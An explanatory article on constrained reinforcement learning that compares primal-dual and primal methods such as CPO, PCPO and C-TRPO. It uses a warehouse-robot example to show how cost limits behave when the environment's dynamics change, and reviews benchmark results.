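# Primal methods for constrained reinforcement learning and their limits when the environment changes

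## Constrained reinforcement learning, primal methods and model deviation

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Constrained reinforcement learning adds one or more costs, each with a limit that the agent's average behaviour must respect. The costs measure things that engineers find awkward to express as reward, such as wear on a robot arm or the power a radio network draws. Most algorithms are either primal-dual or primal. Primal-dual methods learn a penalty weight for each cost alongside the agent's behaviour, while primal methods build the limit into each update of that behaviour. Both usually assume that the agent will work in the environment where it trained.

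### Policies, returns and advantages

The underlying model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, a distribution over starting states and a transition kernel $P(s'\mid s,a)$, the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

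For example, a warehouse robot might earn reward for delivering parcels. Its state is its position and load, and its actions are movements. The kernel describes how movement commands change the robot's position. On dry concrete, "forward" nearly always moves it one tile, but on a wet patch it may slip and stay where it is. Forklifts cross one part of the floor, so the owner wants the robot to spend little time there.

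A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, measure a policy by its expected discounted return,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of its face value.

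The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the policy. The action-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy. The advantage is the difference, $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$. If turning left at a junction has a positive advantage, the robot would do better by turning left there more often. Learning algorithms estimate these quantities from experience because they rarely know the kernel.

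### The constrained problem and its average limit

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function $C(s,a,s')$ and a limit $d$. The cost return $J_C(\pi)$ has the same form as $J(\pi)$, with costs in place of rewards, and the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d.$$

A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. Some papers replace the cost with a utility that must stay above a floor, which is equivalent because a change of sign turns one form into the other. Achiam and colleagues refer readers to Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph for the full theory.

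If the robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step in the forklift zone, $J_C$ is its expected discounted time there and $d$ is the budget for that time. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the discounted sum along one trajectory is a random variable. The CMDP limits only its mean, so a single episode may go well over $d$.

A policy can meet its budget on average and still exceed it on individual shifts. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the robot picks one of two routes for each shift. The shortcut delivers 10 parcels and takes 20 steps in the zone, while the detour delivers 6 parcels and takes none. With an average budget of 10 steps per shift, the best policy picks each route with probability one half. It averages 8 parcels and exactly 10 steps in the zone, but every shift on the shortcut uses twice the budget. An owner who wants every shift to stay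 within 10 steps needs a different constraint.

The coin toss reflects a general difference between CMDPs and ordinary MDPs. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that picks one fixed action per state, but a CMDP may not. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, gives a two-state example in which the best policy must randomise and the right probability depends on where the agent is likely to start. Even so, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, so the agent needs no memory.

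### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

The classical way to handle a constraint is to charge for it. The Lagrangian subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to the overspend,

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0,$$

and the multiplier $\lambda$ sets the rate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price of constraint violation. For any fixed $\lambda$ the constraint disappears, and what remains is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $R-\lambda C$.

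A primal-dual method alternates between two updates. It improves the policy for the current price, then measures the cost and adjusts the price:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\},$$

with step size $\eta$. When the policy overspends, the price rises and the next policy has more reason to avoid the cost. When the policy underspends, the price falls, though never below zero.

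In the warehouse, the two routes are equally good at $\lambda=0.2$, where the penalty for 20 steps in the zone equals the reward for 4 parcels. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0, $\eta=0.015$, and the robot always chooses the best route for the current $\lambda$. It takes the shortcut twice, which raises $\lambda$ to 0.15 and then to 0.30. The detour is now better, and because it avoids the zone, $\lambda$ drops back to 0.15. The robot then alternates between the shortcut and the detour forever. Averaged over time, it meets the limit, but every second policy uses twice the allowed number of steps in the zone.

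Learned policies change more gradually than that, and the same pattern appears as an oscillation. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace it to the multiplier's update rule, which adds up past violations. This is integral control, and it tends to overshoot because the multiplier keeps rising until the policy is back under the limit, and by then the multiplier is too high. Convergence proofs have also relied on updating the multiplier more slowly than the policy, so many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. Stooke and colleagues add terms that depend on the current violation and its rate of change, which damped the oscillations in their experiments. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) introduces another controller for the multiplier, and *Augmented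 Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the instability a broadly recognised challenge, even with one scalar multiplier.

### Why strong duality justifies the price

For each $\lambda$, the maximum of the Lagrangian over policies is at least as large as the best reward that any policy satisfying the constraints can earn. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ that minimizes this upper bound. If the smallest bound equals the optimal value of the constrained problem, strong duality holds, and solving the dual problem gives that optimal value. Any difference between the smallest bound and the optimal value is the duality gap.

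Convex problems usually have no gap, but the CMDP is not convex in the policy. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the gap is zero all the same, given bounded rewards and Slater's condition, which requires some policy to meet every constraint with room to spare. (The detour does so in the warehouse.) Their proof changes the variable. In place of the policy it works with the occupation measure,

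$$\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a),$$

the discounted share of time that the agent spends on each state-action pair. Reward and cost are both linear in $\rho$. The set of possible occupation measures is convex, so for any two policies there is a third whose occupation measure is a given mixture of theirs. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the limit, and that is the shape for which a price loses nothing. In the warehouse, raising the budget from 0 to 20 steps raises the best delivery rate in a straight line from 6 to 10 parcels. The slope is 0.2, which is also the break-even price.

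Neural networks cannot represent every policy, so the result holds only approximately for them. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total difference of $\epsilon$ in every state, the loss is at most a constant times $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The constant grows with the size of the rewards and of the multipliers, and at $\gamma=0.99$ dividing by $1-\gamma$ multiplies the error by 100. They also acknowledge that common networks, which output only the mean and perhaps the variance of an action, are mostly not universal approximators in the required sense. In a small grid world with an unsafe bridge and a safe detour, the measured gap effectively vanished when they solved exactly for the best policy at each setting of the multipliers, and widened when they used coarser policies.

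A zero gap gives the optimal value but not necessarily an optimal policy. At $\lambda=0.2$, always taking the shortcut, never taking it and every mixture of the two are equally good for the robot, so even the correct multiplier does not single out the coin toss. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) address this weakness in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a monitoring task in which an agent must divide its time between regions and no fixed weighting of the rewards forces the right division. They prove that an agent which keeps updating its multiplier while it acts will meet the constraints in the long run with near-optimal reward. But the policy reached at any one point in the iteration may not do so if the updates stop there. They therefore give the multiplier to the policy as an extra part of the state and keep updating it after training.

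### What "primal" means

The main argument for doing without a multiplier is that it responds slowly. *CRPO* (Xu, Lang and Lan, 2020) describes primal approaches as those that enforce constraints through the objective or the update process, without dual variables (Lagrange multipliers). Researchers do not apply the label consistently. *CRPO* lists constrained policy optimisation (CPO), by Achiam and colleagues, among the primal-dual methods, while *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) puts it in a separate group of trust-region methods, which keep each new policy close to the last.

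More precisely, a method is primal if it carries no Lagrange multiplier from one iteration to the next. It may still compute multipliers within an update, as CPO does when it solves a small dual problem to find its next step, as long as it then discards them. To restart a primal-dual run from a saved policy, an engineer must also have saved $\lambda$, because a different $\lambda$ would move the same policy in a different direction. In a primal method, the current policy and fresh estimates of its reward and cost are enough to determine the constrained step.

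Once a policy is back under its limit, a primal method can return to improving reward at the next update, whereas a primal-dual method can do so only after its multiplier shrinks. Xu and colleagues add that primal methods have fewer settings to tune, since they don't need a starting value or learning rate for a multiplier. But primal methods are not better in every respect. Stooke and colleagues note that CPO requires a time-consuming line search, and that simple Lagrangian algorithms did as well or better in an earlier comparison on Safety Gym, a benchmark suite for safe reinforcement learning.

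### Model deviation and uncertainty sets

The discussion so far has assumed a single transition kernel. The cost return depends on that kernel and can be written more fully as $J_C(\pi,P)$. A policy that meets its cost limit under one kernel may therefore exceed it under another. Model deviation is a difference between the kernel in training and the kernel in deployment. Sun and colleagues name three causes: an environment that changes over time, a gap between simulator and reality, and adversarial attack. A robot's tyres wearing down and losing grip is an example of the first. Grand-Clément adds a statistical cause, since a kernel estimated from a finite record of transitions will be somewhat wrong even if the environment stays the same.

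Suppose the warehouse floor is more slippery than the simulator assumed, so the shortcut takes 25 steps in the zone instead of 20. The robot still tosses a fair coin, but its average rises to 12.5 steps, a quarter over budget, even though its policy has not changed.

Robust methods prepare for this with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of kernels that the designer considers plausible. The set is centred on the nominal model $\hat P$, the kernel on which the algorithm trains. A simple set contains every kernel whose probabilities are all within $\epsilon$ of the nominal ones. Grand-Clément suggests setting $\epsilon$ separately for each transition, according to how often it appears in the data. The algorithm then evaluates a policy by its worst result over the set, as if an adversary picked the kernel after seeing the policy.

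Most work adds a structural assumption, $(s,a)$-rectangularity. It requires

$$\mathcal{P}=\bigotimes_{s,a}\mathcal{P}_s^a,$$

so that each state-action pair has its own set of possible next-state distributions and the adversary chooses from each set independently. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts the assumption expressly to keep the problem tractable. Grand-Clément shows how it lets classical MDP algorithms carry over to the robust case.

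Without rectangularity, the best robust policy may need memory, which makes it harder to compute and to store. In one of his examples, an agent has two actions and does not know which of them always leads to a good state worth 1 and which to a bad state worth nothing. Both states lead back to the start. A policy without memory can do no better than toss a coin on every visit, for a worst-case return of about 2.4 at $\gamma=0.9$. A policy with memory tosses the coin once, sees which state follows and acts correctly from then on, for about 4.3. A rectangular version of the set would remove the need for memory, but the adversary could then send both actions to the bad state at once, and every policy would have a worst case of zero. A rectangular set is similarly pessimistic about a floor that is wet or dry as a whole, because it includes kernels in which each tile is slippery or not independently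 of its neighbours.

With the set in place, the robust constrained problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}J(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}J_C(\pi,P)\le d.$$

Sun and colleagues use a lower bound on utility, so their constraint contains a minimum where this one has a maximum. The worst-case kernel for the reward can differ from the one for the cost. For example, a blocked detour may reduce deliveries most, while a slippery shortcut adds most to the time in the zone. If the shortcut may take between 20 and 25 steps, the robot can use it on at most 40% of shifts, and its average falls from 8 parcels to 7.6. This loss comes from the robust constraint and occurs even if the floor turns out to be dry.

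Taking separate worst cases for the reward and the constraints also creates theoretical problems. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) constructs an example in which memoryless policies can be suboptimal even though the uncertainty set is rectangular. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample showing that strong duality can also fail, which removes the main justification for primal-dual methods.

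### Satisfaction in training and in deployment

Papers on safe reinforcement learning use "constraint satisfaction" for two different guarantees. Constraint satisfaction during training means that each policy the algorithm tries keeps its cost return within the limit, or close to it, under the training kernel. Achiam and colleagues claim a guarantee of this kind for CPO, with an error term. Constraint satisfaction in deployment means that the final policy satisfies the constraint under whatever kernel the deployment environment has.

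A method can satisfy a constraint during training but not after the environment changes, or vice versa. If the robot learns on the real floor, among real forklifts, every policy it tries has consequences, so satisfying the constraint during training is urgent. But even a run without violations gives no assurance that the robot will satisfy the constraint next winter, when the floor is wet. If the robot learns in a simulator, it can violate the constraint a thousand times without harming anyone. The final policy's behavior outside the simulator then matters most, and a smoother multiplier or a more careful update does not by itself ensure that this policy will satisfy the constraint there.

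Sun and colleagues aim to provide both guarantees with one algorithm, robust constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), which bounds the violation at each iteration for every kernel in the uncertainty set. The bound does not cover kernels outside the set. A robot that takes the shortcut on 40% of shifts stays within its limit as long as the crossing takes no more than 25 steps. If the crossing takes 30, the average is 12 and the robot exceeds its limit again.

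## Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and its projection variant

A primal method has to predict, from the current policy's data alone, whether the next policy will keep the cost within the limit. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps each policy change small so that this prediction stays usable. Of the nearby policies whose predicted cost is within the limit, CPO picks the one with the highest predicted reward.

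### Predicting the cost of an untried policy

The prediction rests on an identity that Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002. For a current policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\pi'$,

$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

Here $A_C^\pi$ is the cost advantage, which is the ordinary advantage with costs in place of rewards, and $d^{\pi'}(s)$ is the discounted share of time the new policy spends in state $s$. The identity is a sum over the states the new policy visits. Each term is the expected cost of taking the new policy's action and then following the old policy, minus the expected cost of following the old policy throughout. The same formula holds for reward.

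Data from the old policy are enough to estimate the advantages, and reweighting the recorded actions by $\pi'(a\mid s)/\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the average advantage over the new policy's actions. The data do not give the new policy's state distribution $d^{\pi'}$, because that policy has not been run yet. CPO therefore uses the old policy's state distribution $d^\pi$. The result is a surrogate, which is easier to estimate than the true quantity.

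The surrogate can underestimate the cost of a new policy. Suppose the warehouse robot turns into the forklift zone with probability 0.1 and, once inside, stops with probability 0.1. Each stop costs 1, so the expected cost is 0.01, ignoring discounting. If a new policy raises both probabilities to 0.2, the true cost becomes 0.04. The surrogate adds 0.01 for the more frequent turns and 0.01 for the more frequent stops, giving 0.03. This is too low because it weights the extra stopping by how often the old policy entered the zone, and the new policy enters twice as often. With a limit of 0.03, the new policy would satisfy the surrogate constraint even though its true cost is a third above the limit.

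The surrogate's error here is the product of the two changes, $0.1\times0.1=0.01$. If both probabilities rose only to 0.11, the error would be $0.01\times0.01=0.0001$. CPO takes small steps because the error shrinks faster than the changes themselves.

### Bounding the error

Achiam and colleagues bound the surrogate's error in two stages. The error cannot exceed the largest average cost advantage in any state,

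$$\epsilon_C=\max_s\big|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}[A_C^\pi(s,a)]\big|,$$

times the total difference between the two state distributions, divided by $1-\gamma$. The difference between the state distributions is in turn at most

$$\|d^{\pi'}-d^{\pi}\|_1\le\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\big],$$

where $D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities in a state. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ reflects the fact that one changed action can alter every later state. Together the two stages give

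$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi,\,a\sim\pi'}\Big[A_C^\pi(s,a)+\frac{2\gamma\epsilon_C}{1-\gamma}D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\Big].$$

This bound uses the average policy difference over the states that the old policy visits, which an algorithm can estimate from its samples. Earlier bounds of this kind used the largest difference in any state.

The derivation uses the same transition kernel for both policies, so their state distributions differ only because the policies choose different actions. The bound has no term for a change in dynamics and therefore doesn't apply when a policy is used in an environment with different dynamics.

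Trust-region algorithms usually measure policy change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies. Pinsker's inequality, $D_{TV}\le\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, lets us state the bound in terms of KL divergence.

### From a strict guarantee to a trust region

An algorithm could use this bound directly by adding the worst-case error to the predicted cost, requiring the total to stay below $d$, and subtracting a similar error term from the predicted reward. Achiam and colleagues show that this procedure would never reduce the true reward or break the limit if it started from a policy that meets the limit.

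The steps would be tiny, however. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon_C=0.1$, the error term is about 1,400 times the square root of the average KL divergence. A policy 5 units of cost below its limit could then change by a divergence of only about 0.000013, even if its predicted cost did not rise at all. CPO therefore drops the error terms and imposes a fixed trust region of size $\delta$:

$$\begin{aligned}\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ &\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\\ \text{subject to}\quad &J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le d,\\ &\bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)\le\delta,\end{aligned}$$

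where $\bar D_{KL}$ is the KL divergence averaged over the states that the current policy visits. Without the cost constraint, this is the update of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an unconstrained algorithm from 2015.

Since the constraint now limits only the predicted cost, the true cost can exceed $d$. Proposition 2 in the CPO paper bounds the excess:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

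With $\delta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon_C=0.1$, the excess term is $0.1414\times0.99\times0.1/0.0001$, or about 140. Costs between 0 and 1 per step have a discounted sum of at most $1/(1-\gamma)=100$, so the bound excludes no possible cost return at these settings.

The bound is even looser at the settings used in the paper's experiments. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.995$, the excess term is about $5{,}600\,\epsilon_C$, while the largest possible discounted sum of such costs is 200. To guarantee an excess of no more than 1, $\epsilon_C$ would have to be below about 0.0002. Part of the looseness arises because $\epsilon_C$ is a maximum over states, however rare they are, while the trust region limits only the average change and so permits a large change in a state the old policy hardly ever visited. The actual error may be far smaller, but only measurements can establish that.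 The proposition also assumes exact expectations and an exact solution to the update, both of which can only be approximated in practice.

### One update in numbers

For a neural network with thousands of parameters, even the simplified problem is too expensive to solve directly. CPO approximates the reward and cost by straight lines and the KL divergence by a quadratic. If $x$ is the change in the network's parameters, the problem becomes

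$$\max_x\ g^\top x\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^\top x\le0,\qquad \tfrac12x^\top Hx\le\delta.$$

The vectors $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of the reward and the cost. The scalar $c=J_C(\pi_k)-d$ is the amount by which the current policy's expected cost exceeds the limit $d$ (negative if there is slack), and $H$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities.

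The problem is convex, so its dual has the same optimal value. The dual has one multiplier $\lambda$ for the trust region and one multiplier $\nu$ for each cost limit, however large the network is. With a single limit it is

$$\max_{\lambda,\nu\ge0}\ -\frac{1}{2\lambda}(g-\nu b)^\top H^{-1}(g-\nu b)+\nu c-\lambda\delta,$$

and its solution gives the parameter change $x=\frac1\lambda H^{-1}(g-\nu b)$. (Achiam and colleagues print the last term as $\lambda\delta/2$, which fits a trust region written without the factor ½.) With one constraint there is a closed formula for both multipliers.

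For a policy with two parameters, $H$ the identity matrix, $g=(1,1)$, $b=(1,0)$, a slack of 0.05 and $\delta=0.02$, the trust region is a disc of radius 0.2. Increasing either parameter raises the reward equally, but increasing the first also raises the cost. TRPO ignores the cost and moves by $(0.141,0.141)$, which exceeds the cost limit by 0.091. CPO can increase the first parameter by at most 0.05, so it increases the second as far as the trust region allows, for a step of $(0.05,0.194)$. Its predicted reward gain is 0.244, compared with 0.283 for TRPO.

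The multipliers behind this step are $\lambda\approx5.16$ and $\nu\approx0.74$. The penalty weight $\nu$ changes the direction from $(1,1)$ to $(0.26,1)$, which is exactly enough for the step to stop at the limit. CPO discards $\nu$ after the update and computes a new value for the next one. The update also uses up all the slack, because CPO's objective doesn't reward leaving any.

### Recovery, line search and cost shaping

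Estimation errors will sometimes push a policy over its limit. The next update may still have a solution. If the policy in the example overspends by 0.1, CPO can move by $(-0.1,0.173)$, which removes the predicted overspend and still improves the reward. But if it overspends by 0.3, no point in a disc of radius 0.2 satisfies the constraint. CPO then ignores the reward and takes the largest step that reduces the cost,

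$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b,$$

which here is $(-0.2,0)$. One such step lowers the predicted overspend to 0.1.

Before accepting any step, CPO checks it with a backtracking line search. The approximations are only accurate near the current policy, so CPO evaluates the surrogate cost and the KL divergence at the proposed parameters and shortens the step until both satisfy their limits. The search reuses the old policy's data, so it corrects errors from the straight-line approximation but not those from the surrogate's use of the old policy's state distribution. In the forklift example, the surrogate would still predict a cost of 0.03 for a policy whose true cost is 0.04.

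Cost shaping adds a margin against the remaining errors. The algorithm constrains $C^+=C+\Delta$ instead of the cost $C$. Because $\Delta$ is never negative, a policy that keeps the shaped cost below $d$ also keeps the true cost below $d$. In the experiments, $\Delta$ was the probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within the next few steps, as predicted by a small neural network learned during training. This prediction signals risk before any cost occurs, which helps when costs are rare.

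### The Circle and Gather experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running fast around a wide circle but incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a strip much narrower than the circle. Only this cost discourages it from leaving the strip, since there are no walls. In Gather, the agent earns 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. They tested a point mass and a four-legged "ant" on both tasks, and a simple humanoid only on Circle. Each policy was a network with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. They used 5 random seeds for the point-mass tasks and 10 for the others. The cost limits ranged from 0.1 in Point-Gather to 10 in the ant and humanoid versions of Circle.

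The main comparison was with a primal-dual baseline that stored its multiplier between updates. The baseline used the same trust region and line search as CPO, to isolate the effect of the multiplier. CPO brought the cost return close to the limit and kept it there in all five combinations of task and agent, and in the two point-mass tasks it matched the limit almost exactly. The primal-dual baseline usually satisfied the limit by the end, but it overshot or overcorrected along the way. In Ant-Circle, its cost looked acceptable until the ant learned to run at around iteration 350. The correct value of the multiplier then rose faster than the updates could raise the stored one, and the cost spiked. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the point-mass tasks but could sharply reduce the reward.

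Fixed penalties were hard to set. In Ant-Circle, policies trained with a penalty weight of 1 pursued reward but incurred very high costs, while those trained with a weight of 5 avoided costs but never learned to earn reward. TRPO, trained without constraints, exceeded the limit in every task, which confirmed that the limits affected behaviour.

Except in Point-Gather, the published curves plot the shaped cost, which is at least as large as the true cost. In a separate comparison on the true cost, shaping helped, but CPO nearly met the limit even without it. For the ant and humanoid, the experimenters also had to change one setting in the standard method of estimating cost advantages, which otherwise led to unsafe steps.

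The experiments support CPO much better than Proposition 2 does, because the measured costs stayed near their limits, which the proposition's bound could not guarantee. But a policy whose cost settles at the limit has no margin if the dynamics later change.

### PCPO: step first, project afterwards

CPO's recovery step gives up reward entirely until the overspend is small enough for the normal update to resume. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, argue that this can slow learning, and they split the update into two parts. Their algorithm, PCPO, first takes a full TRPO step as if there were no cost limit. If the result breaks the limit, PCPO moves to the nearest point that satisfies the linearised constraint. With the same approximations as CPO, the TRPO step $x_0$ is the largest multiple of $H^{-1}g$ that stays inside the trust region,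 and the complete update is

$$x=x_0-\frac{\max(0,\;c+b^\top x_0)}{b^\top L^{-1}b}\,L^{-1}b.$$

The numerator is the predicted constraint violation after the TRPO step, or zero if there is none. The matrix $L$ determines what "nearest" means. PCPO measures distance by KL divergence when $L=H$, and by Euclidean distance between parameters when $L$ is the identity.

In the two-parameter example, PCPO steps to $(0.141,0.141)$ and then slides back along the first axis to $(0.05,0.141)$. Its predicted reward gain is 0.191, less than CPO's 0.244, because it doesn't use the room that the projection frees in the trust region. The advantage of PCPO appears when the policy is well over the limit:

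| Policy before the update | CPO's step | PCPO's step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 under the limit | (0.05, 0.194) | (0.05, 0.141) |
| 0.1 over the limit | (−0.1, 0.173) | (−0.1, 0.141) |
| 0.3 over the limit | (−0.2, 0), recovery | (−0.3, 0.141) |

Starting from an overspend of 0.3, PCPO removes all of the predicted overspend in one update, while CPO's recovery step leaves 0.1. The predicted reward falls by 0.16 with PCPO and by 0.2 with CPO. But PCPO's step is 0.33 long, which takes it outside the trust region of radius 0.2, where the approximations are less reliable. For a policy that meets its limit, Yang and colleagues prove the same worst-case excess as Proposition 2, assuming a convex constraint set and projection by KL divergence. For a policy that overspends by $b^+$, they account for the longer step by replacing $\delta$ in the bound with $\delta+(b^+)^2/(2b^\top H^{-1}b)$. In the example,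 this raises the value from 0.02 to 0.065 and makes the excess term 1.8 times as large, if nothing else changes. At realistic discount factors, PCPO's bounds are as uninformative as CPO's.

Yang and colleagues compared the algorithms on Circle, Gather and two traffic problems, with five runs per task. In one traffic problem, the agent controlled traffic lights and could not leave any light red for more than 7 seconds. In the other, it controlled a group of autonomous cars at a merge and had to avoid holding up human drivers. Across the tasks, PCPO averaged 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15% more reward than earlier methods. For the same reward improvement, it had 66 times less violation than CPO in the point-mass Circle task and 15 times less in Gather. Projection by parameter distance met the limits more reliably, while projection by KL divergence gave steadier reward.

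The step size probably contributed to the gap. All algorithms used $\delta=10^{-4}$, a hundredth of the value in CPO's original experiments. This makes CPO's recovery steps a tenth as long as in those experiments, while PCPO's projection has no such cap and can return the policy to the limit at once. PCPO's large advantage over CPO may therefore not carry over to other step sizes.

PCPO's rewards compared less well in later studies. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that PCPO kept its costs within the threshold but earned mediocre rewards on two tasks from Safety Gym, the suite that Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) found a larger shortfall in *CSPO*. On a simulated ant with a speed limit, PCPO earned a return of 1,729 at a cost of 18.5, while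 CPO earned 3,056 at a cost of 19.6. Both costs were under the limit of 25.

### Trust regions that contain only safe policies

CPO and PCPO adjust for the limit only when a step would cross it. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) gives this and noise in the estimated cost advantages as the two reasons why CPO tends in practice to oscillate around the limit with high overshoot. A policy can approach the limit without slowing down, and a small estimation error then carries it across.

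Their algorithm, C-TRPO, changes the measure of distance that defines the trust region. To the usual KL divergence it adds a term that grows without bound as the new policy's cost approaches $d$. No trust region of finite size can then contain a policy at or over the limit. One choice for the extra term comes from the function $-\log$ of the remaining slack. If a step would use up a fraction $r$ of the slack, the term equals

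$$\beta\,\big[-\log(1-r)-r\big],$$

where $\beta$ sets its strength. With $\beta=1$, using half the slack adds 0.19 to the distance and using nine-tenths adds 1.40. A trust region of size 0.01 therefore allows a single update to use at most about 13.5% of the slack, whereas CPO used all of it in the two-parameter example. The policy slows down as it nears the limit, and each step tends to run alongside the limit rather than straight towards it.

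If C-TRPO could solve this problem exactly, a run that started with a safe policy would never violate the constraint. But the distance depends on the new policy's true cost, which the algorithm has to predict with the same kind of surrogate that CPO uses. A prediction error can still push the policy over the limit, and C-TRPO then takes a recovery step that only reduces cost. Milosevic and colleagues report that C-TRPO has smaller violations than common alternatives and achieves competitive returns. They measure violations by cost regret, which adds up how far the policy exceeded the limit at each training iteration. Policies under the limit count as zero, so they cannot offset earlier violations.

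Other variants keep the trust-region approach but change the constraint. *TRC* (2023), for instance, limits the conditional value at risk (the average cost over the worst fraction of outcomes) instead of the mean cost over all outcomes.

### What later benchmarks measured

Belouadah and colleagues (2026) compared twelve algorithms on nine tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, using five seeds and a cost limit of 25 per episode. They were promoting their own primal-dual method, but they ran the other algorithms from a shared public library. The table gives results for seven of the tasks. Each cell shows the return followed by the cost, both as interquartile means (averages of the middle half of the values) over the last 100 training epochs. PPO-Lagrangian combines proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler relative of TRPO, with a stored multiplier.

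| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,056 / 19.6 | 3,043 / 18.0 | 3,134 / 24.3 |
| Humanoid | 6,213 / 18.3 | 5,451 / 15.9 | 6,415 / 25.5 |
| Hopper | 1,639 / 28.1 | 1,597 / 23.2 | 607 / 22.6 |
| PointGoal | 22.6 / 26.9 | 19.3 / 24.8 | 21.8 / 22.0 |
| PointButton | 7.0 / 25.0 | 6.5 / 28.9 | 9.1 / 24.1 |
| CarGoal | 26.7 / 27.4 | 23.1 / 28.3 | 27.7 / 26.8 |
| CarButton | 0.85 / 33.3 | 0.65 / 34.8 | 0.52 / 25.8 |

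CPO's cost ended above the limit in four of the seven tasks. In Hopper the excess could be chance, since the confidence interval includes the limit of 25. The excess was small but clear in PointGoal (about 8%) and CarGoal (about 10%), and it was a third in CarButton. These figures are from the end of training, after the policy had ten million steps to settle. They are much worse than the original finding that CPO holds its cost almost exactly at the limit, at least for navigation tasks with unsafe regions.

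C-TRPO stayed under the limit in the three running tasks, where the cost penalises excessive speed, but exceeded it in three of the four navigation tasks. In those three, its cost was higher than CPO's and its return was lower. Its safe trust region evidently did not compensate for poor cost estimates there. PPO-Lagrangian also exceeded the limit in three tasks, but by at most 1.8, compared with 8.3 for CPO and 9.8 for C-TRPO. It was weak on Hopper, where its return was little more than a third of CPO's and varied widely between runs.

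*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark built for fast simulation, also found a Lagrangian method the most reliable at meeting cost limits. PPO-Lagrangian was the only baseline to meet every limit on the second and third of the benchmark's three levels. The strongest baselines on reward and cost together were P3O, which uses a fixed penalty, and FOCOPS. FOCOPS earned the highest safe reward in six environments and met the limit in 83% of them, but it isn't a primal method because it keeps a multiplier from one update to the next.

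Fewer studies look at violations during training, which CPO was meant to prevent. *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (2024) tested CPO on a small control task with a discounted cost limit of 0.01. CPO learned a safe policy within 100 to 150 episodes, while an unconstrained learner needed around 400 to master the task. But CPO was not entirely safe during training, and its final policy took about 80 steps to finish the task, compared with about 50 for the unconstrained policy.

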